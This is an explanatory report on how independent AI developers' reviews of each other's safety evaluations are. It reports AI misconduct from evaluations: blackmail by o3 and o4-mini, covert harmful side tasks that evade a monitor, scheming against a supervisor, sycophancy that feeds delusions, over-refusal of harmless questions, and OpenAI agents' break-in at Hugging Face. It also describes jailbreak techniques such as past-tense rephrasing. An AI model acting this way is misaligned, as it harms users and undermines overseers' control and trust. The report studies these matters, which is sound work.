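# Independence of peer review and mutual recognition in AI safety evaluations

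## What counts as peer review, mutual recognition and independent evaluation

Peer review in AI safety is the examination of one AI developer's model, tests or safety argument by another developer. The practice is new. In 2025, the developers OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a shared standards body modeled on the American regulator for brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 at the latest and without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If two developers review each other and both pass, how much the public learns depends on whether an unsafe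 model would have failed, which a pass alone cannot show.

Peer review is reciprocal when the reviewed developer also reviews its reviewer, now or later. Mutual recognition goes further, because the parties accept each other's results without repeating the work, so they also accept any mistakes in them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding holds only for the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator examined, and should not carry over automatically to a new deployment or group of users. They are writing about licensed outside verifiers, but the same limit applies to a result that one developer accepts from another.

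### Evaluations, system cards and safety cases

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation running it, and keeps "verification" for checking whether one specific claim is true. Under either definition, the results describe a single moment. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls an evaluation a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's behaviour and risks, collects many such results, often including some from outsiders. A developer can publish a long system card of accurate results without explaining why they show that the model is safe enough to release.

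A safety case has to explain exactly that. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The format comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and it starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces. Their own sketch for an AI model shows the parts:

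- The claim is that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million.
- The argument is that the model could not do such harm even if it tried, because it stays short of a list of dangerous capabilities.
- The evidence includes evaluation reports, the findings of outside testers who attacked the model, and a forecast of how much users could improve it after release.
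- The scope sets out the conditions under which all this holds. Once the model improves beyond an agreed buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

Safety engineers call a doubt that would break such an argument a defeater. In this sketch, the model might have hidden an ability during testing, the experts might have drawn the list of dangerous capabilities too short, or someone might later find a better way of prompting the model. A defeater can break the argument even if every number in the case is correct. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mentions an Anthropic model known as "Hacker-Opus". The company's automated alignment tests, which look for behaviour at odds with the developer's intentions, did not detect severe misalignment in it, so a safety case built on those tests would have looked well supported. Yet the same model showed a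 strong tendency to join a simulated cyber-attack.

A reviewer of a safety case has to look for defeaters as well as rerun tests, and that takes skill, time and access. Buhl and colleagues cite critics of safety cases who worry that few people can do this well and that a weak case then gives false assurance. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

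### Who reviews, and on whose terms

A third-party evaluator is an assessor that does not build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) or belong to a company that does. Government institutes also meet this definition, but they have a separate row below because their funding comes from a different source.

| Reviewer | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it sees | Who decides what is published |
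|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | The developer | The developer | Potentially everything | The developer |
| Another developer | The two companies, by agreement | Each company can cover its own work | What a company will show a competitor | Whatever the two companies agree |
| Third-party evaluator | Usually the developer | The developer or philanthropists | Anything from outside access to the model up to internal records and staff | The evaluator or the developer, depending on the contract |
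| Government institute | The state creates it; developers often let it in voluntarily | Taxpayers | Mostly what the developer agrees to share | The institute, within any terms it has agreed |

The developer is named throughout this table. Kalkar and colleagues similarly complain that frontier companies across the field largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays and what gets published. Legislation changes this less than one might expect. Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028, but under the wording that Charnock and colleagues quote, the developer must itself "retain" the auditor.

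A developer that reviews its own model has the best access to the evidence but the worst incentives. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. A rival developer does not face that deadline and has staff who know how to test a frontier model, but it probably lacks access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI feared that outside evaluators on their premises might take secrets to competitors, and discussed having employees watch them. A company with these concerns about a non-profit evaluator is unlikely to give a competitor more access.

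Third-party evaluators have usually tested models from outside, through the same kind of interface that customers use, but some get more access. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) based its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* partly on five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An earlier METR review also used interviews with key employees. Such work has no settled source of funding. Philanthropists have funded some of it, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their support unpredictable and insufficient.

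Government institutes avoid that problem and have a decent record. Brundage and colleagues credit the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety issues that developers addressed before release. Nine countries and the European Union now cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which has published guidance for third-party evaluators.

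### Four kinds of independence

ISO 26262, a standard for car makers, grades reviewers by their distance on the organisation chart from the people whose work they review: a different person, then a different team, then a different department. Koopman, in *Independence and Safety*, finds this too weak for robotaxis, because a whole company can want the same answer. He considers a review independent if the reviewers are competent and have no substantive incentive to state a particular outcome. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, focus on whether evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence. Anthropic lists expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish as separate things an evaluator needs; Boero (2026) gives the full list in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

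These accounts overlap without matching, and the word "independent" covers at least four things that can come apart.

Financial independence means that the reviewer's income and wealth do not depend on the result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is funding evaluation work by the consultancy Accenture, which is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Even if Accenture's evaluators had their own management, chose every test and wrote the whole report, their employer would still have a large commercial relationship to protect. Anthropic concedes the point about funding, at least. It would prefer pooled or government money, and its *Partnering with Accenture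 on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system for such funding exists.

Organisational independence means that the reviewer does not answer to the people whose work is under review. Koopman imagines a safety assessor whose boss, the head of engineering, earns a large bonus if the sign-off comes on time. Even if the assessor owns no shares, chooses the tests freely and has a written right to publish, the head of engineering can still replace them. An outside consultant who helped prepare the safety case has a related problem, because they would be assessing their own work.

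Methodological independence means that the reviewer decides what to test and how, and can run the tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, lists it among the benefits of bringing in third parties. Kenya's AI Safety Institute is separate from every developer but has fallen short of this kind of independence. In a 2025 joint exercise, its researchers built new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, and they are listed as co-authors of the report. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. They also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that those that controlled a test's design, but not the computers, funding and model access it needed, were at most partly independent.

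Editorial independence means that the reviewer decides what the report says and when it is published. Reuters saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A non-profit with its own grants, managers and tests can sign that contract and then need permission to publish its most important findings. Protecting real secrets is a legitimate reason for such a clause, but information about a model's risks is sometimes also a trade secret, and someone has to decide whether disclosure or secrecy takes priority.

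Another developer can do quite well on all four counts, since it takes no fee, has its own managers, brings its own tests and may publish its own report. It will find Koopman's condition about incentives harder to meet, because a company that expects to be reviewed itself has a stake in how strict reviews are.

### Three ways a review can be too favourable

Leniency is how much more favourable a review is than the evidence warrants. It can enter at different stages, even if the reviewer writes nothing false.

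The plainest form is a softened finding, where the reviewer sees a problem and describes it more gently than it deserves. Outsiders can rarely tell when this has happened. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, reported on the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They disclosed that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from redactions, they had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Some edits of this kind just make a report better. But the two organisations also said they had worried that the report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped judgement calls in the drafting. This shows how well-meaning reviewers could soften a finding, though it doesn't prove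 that these reviewers did.

Leniency through scope is harder to spot, because the report may be entirely accurate even though the reviewer never looked at the weak points. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed an assessment with METR that covers misaligned behaviour in a single large training run. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that none of OpenAI's four new assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. A narrow scope can have innocent causes, such as a small team or a first attempt. It becomes leniency when someone presents the result as a verdict on more than the reviewer examined.

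A developer can also distort the public record by withholding results. If it commissions ten honest reviews, receives six favorable and four unfavorable ones, and publishes only the six, the record is wrong even though no reviewer was lenient. Contracts can give developers the power to do this. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, needs the company's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio did publish a review of the previous report, so the approval rule alone is not evidence that any results have been withheld.

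A favourable review is not necessarily biased, because some models are safe enough for their stated use and an honest reviewer will pass them. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 models are sound (all the figures here are invented). A strict reviewer passes 99% of the sound models and 10% of the unsound ones, so 812 models pass and about 98% of those are sound. A lenient reviewer also passes 99% of the sound models but passes 80% of the unsound ones, so 952 models pass and 83% of those are sound. The public could have assumed before any review that a model had an 80% chance of being sound, so it learns almost nothing from the lenient reviewer's pass.

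The number of passes doesn't show which reviewer is lenient either. If the strict reviewer gets a better batch, with 960 sound models in 1,000, it passes about 954, almost the same number as the lenient reviewer passed from the worse batch. To tell the two apart, someone has to find out what each does with a model that ought to fail.

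## Why a developer might go easy, or hard, on a rival

Suppose that a developer is testing a competitor's model and finds a serious flaw. It can put the flaw in its published report or leave it out. The choice depends partly on what it expects the competitor to do later, and a small model makes the trade-off easier to follow. The model has six quantities:

- g is what the reviewer gains by reporting the flaw. This includes credibility as a tester and any benefit from the rival's setback.
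- q is the chance that the rival will later review the reviewer.
- L is what the reviewer would lose from a harsh review.
- δ (delta) is the weight that the reviewer gives to future losses, from 0 (ignores them) to 1 (counts them like present ones).
- p is the chance that the flaw surfaces later anyway.
- R is the damage to a reviewer that stayed silent if the flaw does surface.

Reporting is worth g − δqL to the reviewer, and silence is worth −pR. The reviewer therefore stays silent when

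δqL > g + pR.

A developer does better by staying silent when the expected loss from retaliation exceeds the reward for speaking up plus the expected loss from exposure. The table gives examples with invented numbers, keeping g = 1, L = 4, δ = 0.8 and R = 10 throughout.

| Chance of a return review (q) | Chance that the flaw surfaces (p) | δqL | g + pR | Better choice for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
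| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.88 | 2.0 | Silence |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.88 | 4.0 | Reporting |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 2.0 | Reporting |

The flaw is equally serious in all three rows. With q at 0.9, the reviewer reports it when p is above about 0.19. With p at 0.1, the reviewer is better off staying silent only if q is above 0.625.

Two companies that review each other every year have a q close to 1, but a larger group can lower it. The Frontier Model Forum had six members when Felstead (2025) wrote *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. If six companies drew their reviewers by lot each year, each would have a one in five chance of drawing any particular rival, which is the 0.2 in the last row. Over five yearly draws, the chance of drawing that rival at least once rises to about 67%, although the reviewer may care less about the later years.

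A rival can retaliate honestly. Frontier models have plenty of faults, so an offended rival can look harder than it otherwise would and report what it finds accurately, without committing misconduct. L is therefore largest for the developer with the most faults to find, which gives the company with the weakest safety work the most reason to go easy on the others.

R may also be smaller than it appears. If a flaw surfaces later, a reviewer that kept silent can plausibly claim that its tests missed it, since honest testers also miss flaws. If that excuse halves R to 5, silence is still the better choice at p = 0.3, by 2.88 to 2.5.

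### What rating sites suggest about retaliation

AI developers have reviewed each other too few times to show whether they hold back for fear of retaliation, but online marketplaces have far more data. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that on eBay, where buyers and sellers rated each other, people rated only 0.3% of transactions negatively. But when one partner left a negative rating, the other did too over 37% of the time, according to *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (2011). Some of those paired complaints were probably sincere rather than retaliatory, because a bad deal can annoy both sides. Only about half of the transactions were rated, so some unhappy customers may have said nothing.

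Evidence from Airbnb supports that suspicion. Fradkin and colleagues found that prompting more users to leave reviews brought in more negative ones, according to *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018). Researchers used to explain inflated ratings by fear of retaliation but now also blame social pressure, according to the same paper. A seller who offers a discount for any review, good or bad, can leave the buyer feeling that they owe a good one. *Boomerang* (2019) reports that workers and the people who hire them tend to "generously round up" when they rate each other online, either to avoid retaliation or to let someone keep working. *Excess reciprocity distorts reputation in online social networks* (2016) compared real rating networks with randomly rewired versions and concluded that ratings given in return bias people's reputations.

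*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) warns that a system of signed, permanent assessments may suppress the negative ones it needs. Hiding who wrote the review is an obvious remedy, but it can't work when two AI developers review each other, and even in a group of six the style of testing might reveal the reviewer.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their 2025 tests of each other's models on the same day, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Unless they exchanged drafts beforehand, neither could have responded to a harsh report by making its own harsher. Same-day publication would not stop either from retaliating in the next round, however.

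A rating site is also a loose comparison because an eBay buyer leaves a few words about a stranger, while a developer writes a long technical report that other experts will read. Accounting firms and nuclear operators have more experience with formal peer review.

### When a rival has reason to be harsh

Developers also gain from each other's failures. In the interview that OODA Loop summarises, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called for joint testing despite what he described as a war for talent, users and the best products. The financial pressure has grown since then. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, thezvi reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI development. He also thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Either company could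 find a damaging safety report on the other's model quite useful.

A harsh review could also be expensive for the company under review. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at the price of its November 2026 share sale, so a 1% fall would reduce its value by $15 billion. This increases rivals' temptation to criticise Anthropic, but it also gives Anthropic more reason to fear a harsh review of its models.

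A small change to the model covers exaggeration. Suppose the reviewer has found only a minor fault but could describe it as serious. Let s be the chance that someone exposes the exaggeration and C the damage to the reviewer if that happens. The reviewer gains from exaggerating when g > δqL + sC. With invented values of s = 0.1 and C = 2, and the other values from the table, the expected loss is 0.84 when q is 0.2. This is less than the gain of 1, so the reviewer exaggerates. When q is 0.9, the expected loss is 3.08 and the reviewer stays fair. The prospect of a return review therefore discourages unfair criticism as well as fair criticism, and removing it isn't enough to make a reviewer honest.

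A reviewer can make a rival's model look worse than it is without inventing anything. It can pick the tests on which the model does worst, switch off safeguards that ordinary customers would have, or dwell on a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts. But the rival knows its own model well and will check every accusation, so it usually replies promptly to exaggerated claims. Nobody has the same reason to check what a report leaves out. Excessive harshness is therefore more likely to be corrected than excessive leniency, except where the rival would have to reveal confidential information to prove its point.

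A developer is more likely to go easy on a rival when the same few companies keep reviewing each other, when outsiders would struggle to find a flaw, or when the developer has the same flaw. It is more likely to be harsh when the review is a one-off, when the two companies compete for the same customers, or when it has no model of its own awaiting review. Both are easier when outsiders can't rerun the tests.

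Both biases can appear in the same report. A developer can be harsh on a weakness that only its rival has and lenient on one they share. The report would look tough and balanced, but its readers would learn nothing about the shared weakness. Anyone estimating a reviewer's leniency would therefore do better to examine each type of flaw separately than to rely on an overall average.

### A shared reputation

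Even if no rival would retaliate, a reviewer faces other pressures, including concern for the industry's shared reputation. A finding that a competitor's model deceives its users might send customers to the reviewer, but it might also convince customers or legislators that no such model is safe.

In that case g can be negative. Suppose g = −1 and p = 0.05, again invented values, and q = 0, so there is no retaliation. The left side of the inequality is then 0 and the right side is −0.5, so the reviewer stays silent even though it has nothing to fear from the rival.

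OpenAI, Anthropic and Google currently have a reason to go easy on each other, because they want their planned standards body to work without government oversight. A run of damning reviews would weaken their argument that they don't need it. Companies selling shares have another reason to keep the public calm. thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly in its filing and tries to sound as normal as possible.

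The same interest can also make a reviewer more candid. If a competitor's model causes a disaster, the whole industry suffers, so each company has a reason to want the others' flaws fixed. Felstead expects collaboration to strengthen this motive as each developer becomes invested in the others' commitment to safety. But the reviewer may find it most convenient to tell the rival about a flaw privately and leave it out of the published report. The model might then become safer, but customers and regulators would still believe the reviewer had found nothing serious.

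### Shared investors and suppliers

Several cloud and chip companies now have money in more than one developer, and some of them build competing models too. By November 2026 the main holdings were as follows:

- Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic when trading in its shares began on 19 November, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. In February it had also joined a funding round at the other company, with a $50 billion investment that OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced. Only $15 billion of that was firm at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026), and the rest depended on conditions.
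- Google held 13.4% of Anthropic, worth about $147 billion at the sale price, while selling its own Gemini models to many of the same businesses.
- Microsoft held 24% of OpenAI in September, down from about 27% a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). It was also among the companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one, as Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reported.
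- Nvidia took $10 billion of that private sale and had announced $30 billion for OpenAI in February. It has also guaranteed $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, according to Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones* (2026). Its largest disclosed shareholding was in SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. finanzen.at's *Nvidia's Biggest Stock Holding Isn't a Chipmaker* (2026) puts that stake at almost $19.7 billion.

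An investor with shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI gains little when a customer leaves one for the other, but loses when a safety finding frightens customers away from both. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes the big technology companies' stakes as hedges on their own AI work. A company with such a hedge wants the whole industry to prosper and has little reason to want developers to publicly attack each other's safety.

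It is much less clear that these investors could do anything about it. The Anthropic shares held by Amazon and Google have no voting rights, and the company's seven co-founders keep control through a special share. There is no public evidence that an investor has asked any developer for a gentler review.

Dependence on suppliers seems the more plausible channel. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". According to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*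 (2026), it also acknowledged that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to computing power.

If Anthropic's researchers found a serious flaw in Gemini, they would be criticising Google, which rents chips to Anthropic, resells its models and owns over an eighth of the company. Google could retaliate without reviewing an Anthropic model, for example by being slow to provide extra chips. In the model, this adds a penalty for reporting that remains even when q is zero. A Google team reviewing Claude would have a simpler conflict, because each 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Google about $1.5 billion on paper. Both pairings are plausible, since Google and Anthropic are two of the three companies planning the standards body.

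OpenAI and Anthropic have no such direct tie. Their conflict of interest comes through shared investors, a weaker link, and they compete hard enough that they may well be more tempted to be harsh than lenient.

### Staff who move between companies

Safety research is a small profession, and a reviewer may hope to work for the company under review. OODA Loop mentions pay packages of $100 million for top researchers. Felstead cites a report that Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple in 2025 with a package of more than $200 million. Few safety testers will ever get such an offer, but even the prospect of an ordinary job could make a reviewer reluctant to embarrass a team that might later interview them.

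Past employment also matters. Anthropic's founders previously worked at OpenAI, so a review between the two companies can involve former colleagues. Reviewers may go easy on friends, or be harsher if they left on bad terms. Former employees may also be better reviewers of a company because they know where people there tend to cut corners. Staff movement is therefore a reason to ask who wrote a review and where they have worked, but by itself it is weak evidence that the review is too lenient.

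### Shared blind spots

A reviewer with no conflicts can still pass an unsafe model if its tests have the same gaps as the developer's own. One aim of the 2025 exercise was to find blind spots in each company's internal evaluations. Felstead likewise argues that testing across companies avoids blind spots unique to one of them. Such testing is much less effective at finding blind spots the companies share.

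The value of a rival's review can depend heavily on whether its tests miss the same dangerous models as the developer's. Suppose each company's tests miss 20% of dangerous models (an invented figure). If the misses are unrelated, only 4% of dangerous models get past both companies. If the rival misses half of the models that the developer missed, 10% get through. If the same models fool both sets of tests, the figure is still 20% and the second review has added nothing. A reader who sees two passes can't tell which case applies.

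A developer might go easy on a rival without meaning to. For example, Anthropic's own automated tests failed to detect the misalignment of its model "Hacker-Opus", and a rival using the same kind of tests would probably have passed it too.

Cooperation can make this problem worse. Felstead recommends that developers jointly build standardised evaluations and share methods, which would spread good techniques quickly and avoid duplicated work. But a second review is valuable mainly because it differs from the first. If every company runs the same tests, a model that can fool one company can probably fool them all.

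### The case for peers

Even with these pressures, a rival developer may be the best reviewer available for some flaws. Its staff build and test similar models every day. If they have watched their own model cheat on a test or hide what it was doing, they know where to look for the same behaviour in another. They can also judge whether a strange result is normal for a model of that size. Few other reviewers have that experience, because they see each model briefly and from the outside.

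Rivals also have the computing power for demanding tests. Some tests need thousands of long runs, or a team that can train special versions of a model for comparison. thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the cost of thoroughly testing a competitor's model would be small by comparison. Felstead adds that companies could pool such resources for safety work, which would help smaller developers most, though antitrust law may discourage some forms of cooperation.

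A skilled reviewer that withholds some findings can still tell the public more than a less skilled one that reports everything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a peer finds 80% of the serious flaws in a model and reports 60% of those, so the public hears about 48% of the flaws. An outside evaluator that finds 40% and reports them all does slightly worse. The peer can also share its unpublished findings privately with the developer, which then has a chance to fix the flaws before release. The outside evaluator does better if the peer reports fewer than half of the flaws it finds, or if the flaws the peer leaves out are the most dangerous.

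## What OpenAI and Anthropic found when they tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI called it the first exercise of its kind. Newer models have since replaced all six of the tested models, so the scores are a poor guide to current products. The two reports are still the fullest public record of what a frontier developer writes about a rival that is reviewing it at the same time.

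*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested two OpenAI models that answer directly, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in text before answering. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the same tests on its own models for comparison.

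The companies tested each other's models through public APIs, which software developers use to send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of its own models' external safety filters because they would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore apply to the models themselves, not to ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can add their own instructions and filters.

Neither company tested an unreleased model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the testing and before publication, so Anthropic's results don't cover it. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its tools didn't suit the API version o3-pro required.

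OpenAI could read Claude's private reasoning, and published several excerpts of it, so it could check whether Claude was planning to mislead someone. Anthropic couldn't run any test that depended on reading a model's reasoning, so it had to judge OpenAI's models by what they said and did.

### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's largest test used one AI model to question another. The questioner, called an auditing agent, ran on a version of Claude Opus 4 that lacked the usual refusals. In each conversation, it started from one of 250 short instructions, played a user, and made up the setting, such as a company's files and messages. The researchers collected about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns, 16 from each side, and another 250 of 80 turns.

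Claude Opus 4 then scored each conversation for behaviours such as helping with misuse or flattering the user. The transcripts did not identify the model being scored unless it named itself. The researchers also read transcripts by hand. They warn that the absolute scores are not meaningful, because the scores depend heavily on which behaviours the auditing agent looked for. Clear differences between models are more informative.

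On most tests, o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's best public models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially on misuse. They often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, and in most cases asking directly was enough. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. In the worst conversations, a model first urged an apparently delusional user to seek help, then began to encourage the delusion a few turns later. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. However, o3 wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

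Anthropic also tried older, hand-built scenarios in which a model has a motive to act against its employer. In a modified version, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. In a separate test, the Claude models completed a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing much more often than OpenAI's models did. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to their own software, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns and so probably made them less capable.

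Anthropic had built its main test setup for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts. But Anthropic also ran its own models in the main test without their extended reasoning mode, which may have held them back against o3. These two handicaps have opposite effects on the comparison, and nobody has measured which was larger.

o3's lead also depended on the method. In a second experiment, an auditor running on Claude Sonnet 4 investigated each model 50 times, mostly through many short attempts instead of long conversations. This time o3 was no better than the Claude 4 models. A reader who saw only the first experiment would think more highly of o3 than a reader who saw only the second, and the same team ran both.

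### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI tested whether a model obeys its instructions in the right order of priority, whether it resists jailbreaks (attempts to trick it into giving forbidden content), whether it makes up facts, and whether it schemes.

| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password protection | Keep a password in its instructions secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
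| Conflicting instructions | Keep to the operator's rules while a user pushes against them | Both Claude models did better than o3 |
| Jailbreaks | Refuse 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 variations | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
| Maths tutor | Guide a student without giving away the answer | o3 and o4-mini did very well; Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin |
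| Factual questions | Answer without web access, or decline when unsure | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 refused less and made more errors |
| Scheming | Complete 13 simulated jobs, 100 times each, that tempt it to cheat or lie | Almost no difference between the two companies' models |

The Claude models were most vulnerable to a simple jailbreak that rephrases a harmful request in the past tense, so that it looks like a question about history. o3 resisted this jailbreak better. Its failures mostly involved encoded text, some translations into less common languages, and combinations of tricks.

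On one set of short factual questions, o3 attempted far more than the Claude models Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but all three had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones across all topics. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions about music, and Opus 4 refused 62%. When they did answer, Sonnet 4 was right 25% of the time and Opus 4 half the time. Out of 100 music questions, Sonnet 4 would therefore get about 5 right and 14 wrong, and Opus 4 about 19 right and 19 wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that the factual tests become almost trivial once a model can search the web.

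For the scheming tests, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies deception in AI models. In one scenario, a model can get access to a restricted tool only by promising its supervisor not to use it, and then finds that using it would produce a much better outcome. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest average rates of scheming, while Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini had higher rates.

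OpenAI's access to reasoning text was useful here. When o3 planned to lie, it typically said so plainly in its reasoning, which makes it easier to monitor. Opus 4 often avoided words connected with deception even while misleading someone. Some models also wrote that they suspected they were being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

### Fairness or courtesy

These results appear to count against the worry that rivals go easy on each other. Anthropic published serious criticism of two widely used OpenAI models. It also rated o3 as highly as its own models, which a company trying to damage a competitor would be unlikely to do. OpenAI criticised Claude's refusals and praised its handling of conflicting instructions.

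But a lenient reviewer could have written a similar report. Suppose a reader initially thinks a reviewer is equally likely to be fair or lenient. If a fair reviewer would write a mixed report like this 60% of the time and a lenient reviewer would do so 50% of the time (both figures are invented), reading it should raise the reader's estimate that the reviewer is fair only from 50% to about 55%. Nobody knows what a perfectly fair report on these models would have contained, so nobody can tell how far the published ones fell short.

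The timing also made criticism less damaging, because each company was mostly criticising models that the other had already improved on. By late August, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it described as substantially better on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 since the testing and found it less prone to misuse and sycophancy.

The exercise was also a fairly easy test of honesty because the models had been on public sale for some time. Many outsiders could have found the same weaknesses, though perhaps not with the filters relaxed. We therefore learn little from the exercise about how either company would treat a flaw that only it could see.

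OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publishing them on the same day. Anthropic said this was to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings, which is sensible because a developer knows its own models well and can quickly spot a test that has gone wrong. But the exchange made same-day publication a weaker safeguard, because it gave each company a chance to ask for gentler wording or to soften its own in return. An outsider would need the earlier versions to tell whether that happened.

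OpenAI's jailbreak results show how hard it is to separate differences between models from grading errors. An automated grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers then read a large selection of the failures and concluded that grading mistakes explained most of the gap. In one case, a landlord wanted to turn away certain tenants, and Opus 4 explained how to screen everyone lawfully and consistently. The grader counted this response as a failure.

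A careful reviewer should do that, but a lenient reviewer would do the same with a rival's disappointing score. OpenAI published examples so that readers could judge for themselves. It found grading mistakes for every model, but more for Claude. A count by people who didn't know which model had written each answer would have been more convincing, especially if they had checked the passes as well as the failures.

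OpenAI also favoured its rival by leaving some of its models' higher scores out of the main comparison. Its models accept a separate "developer message" that helps them stick to instructions. With it, o3 scored above 0.98 on the maths tutor test and GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75. OpenAI excluded these scores because Claude has no equivalent. This seems fair, since including them would have compared different things.

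Anthropic's summary was more favourable to o4-mini than its detailed findings were. According to the summary, o3 and o4-mini were, overall, aligned as well as Anthropic's own models or better. Further down, Bowman and colleagues group o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including misuse. This may only be the result of compression, since an overall judgement can differ from the results on particular measures. Still, someone who read only the summary would think too well of o4-mini, and a softened finding would look the same to an outsider.

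The choice of tests could bias the results even if every researcher was scrupulous. Each company mostly used tests that it had developed to find problems in its own models, and such tests tend to make another company's models look better than they are. OpenAI's testers had discovered the prompts for the conflicting-instructions test by attacking OpenAI models, then replayed them to Claude, which may have weaknesses that those prompts would not expose. Likewise, OpenAI and Apollo had developed almost all of the scheming scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models.

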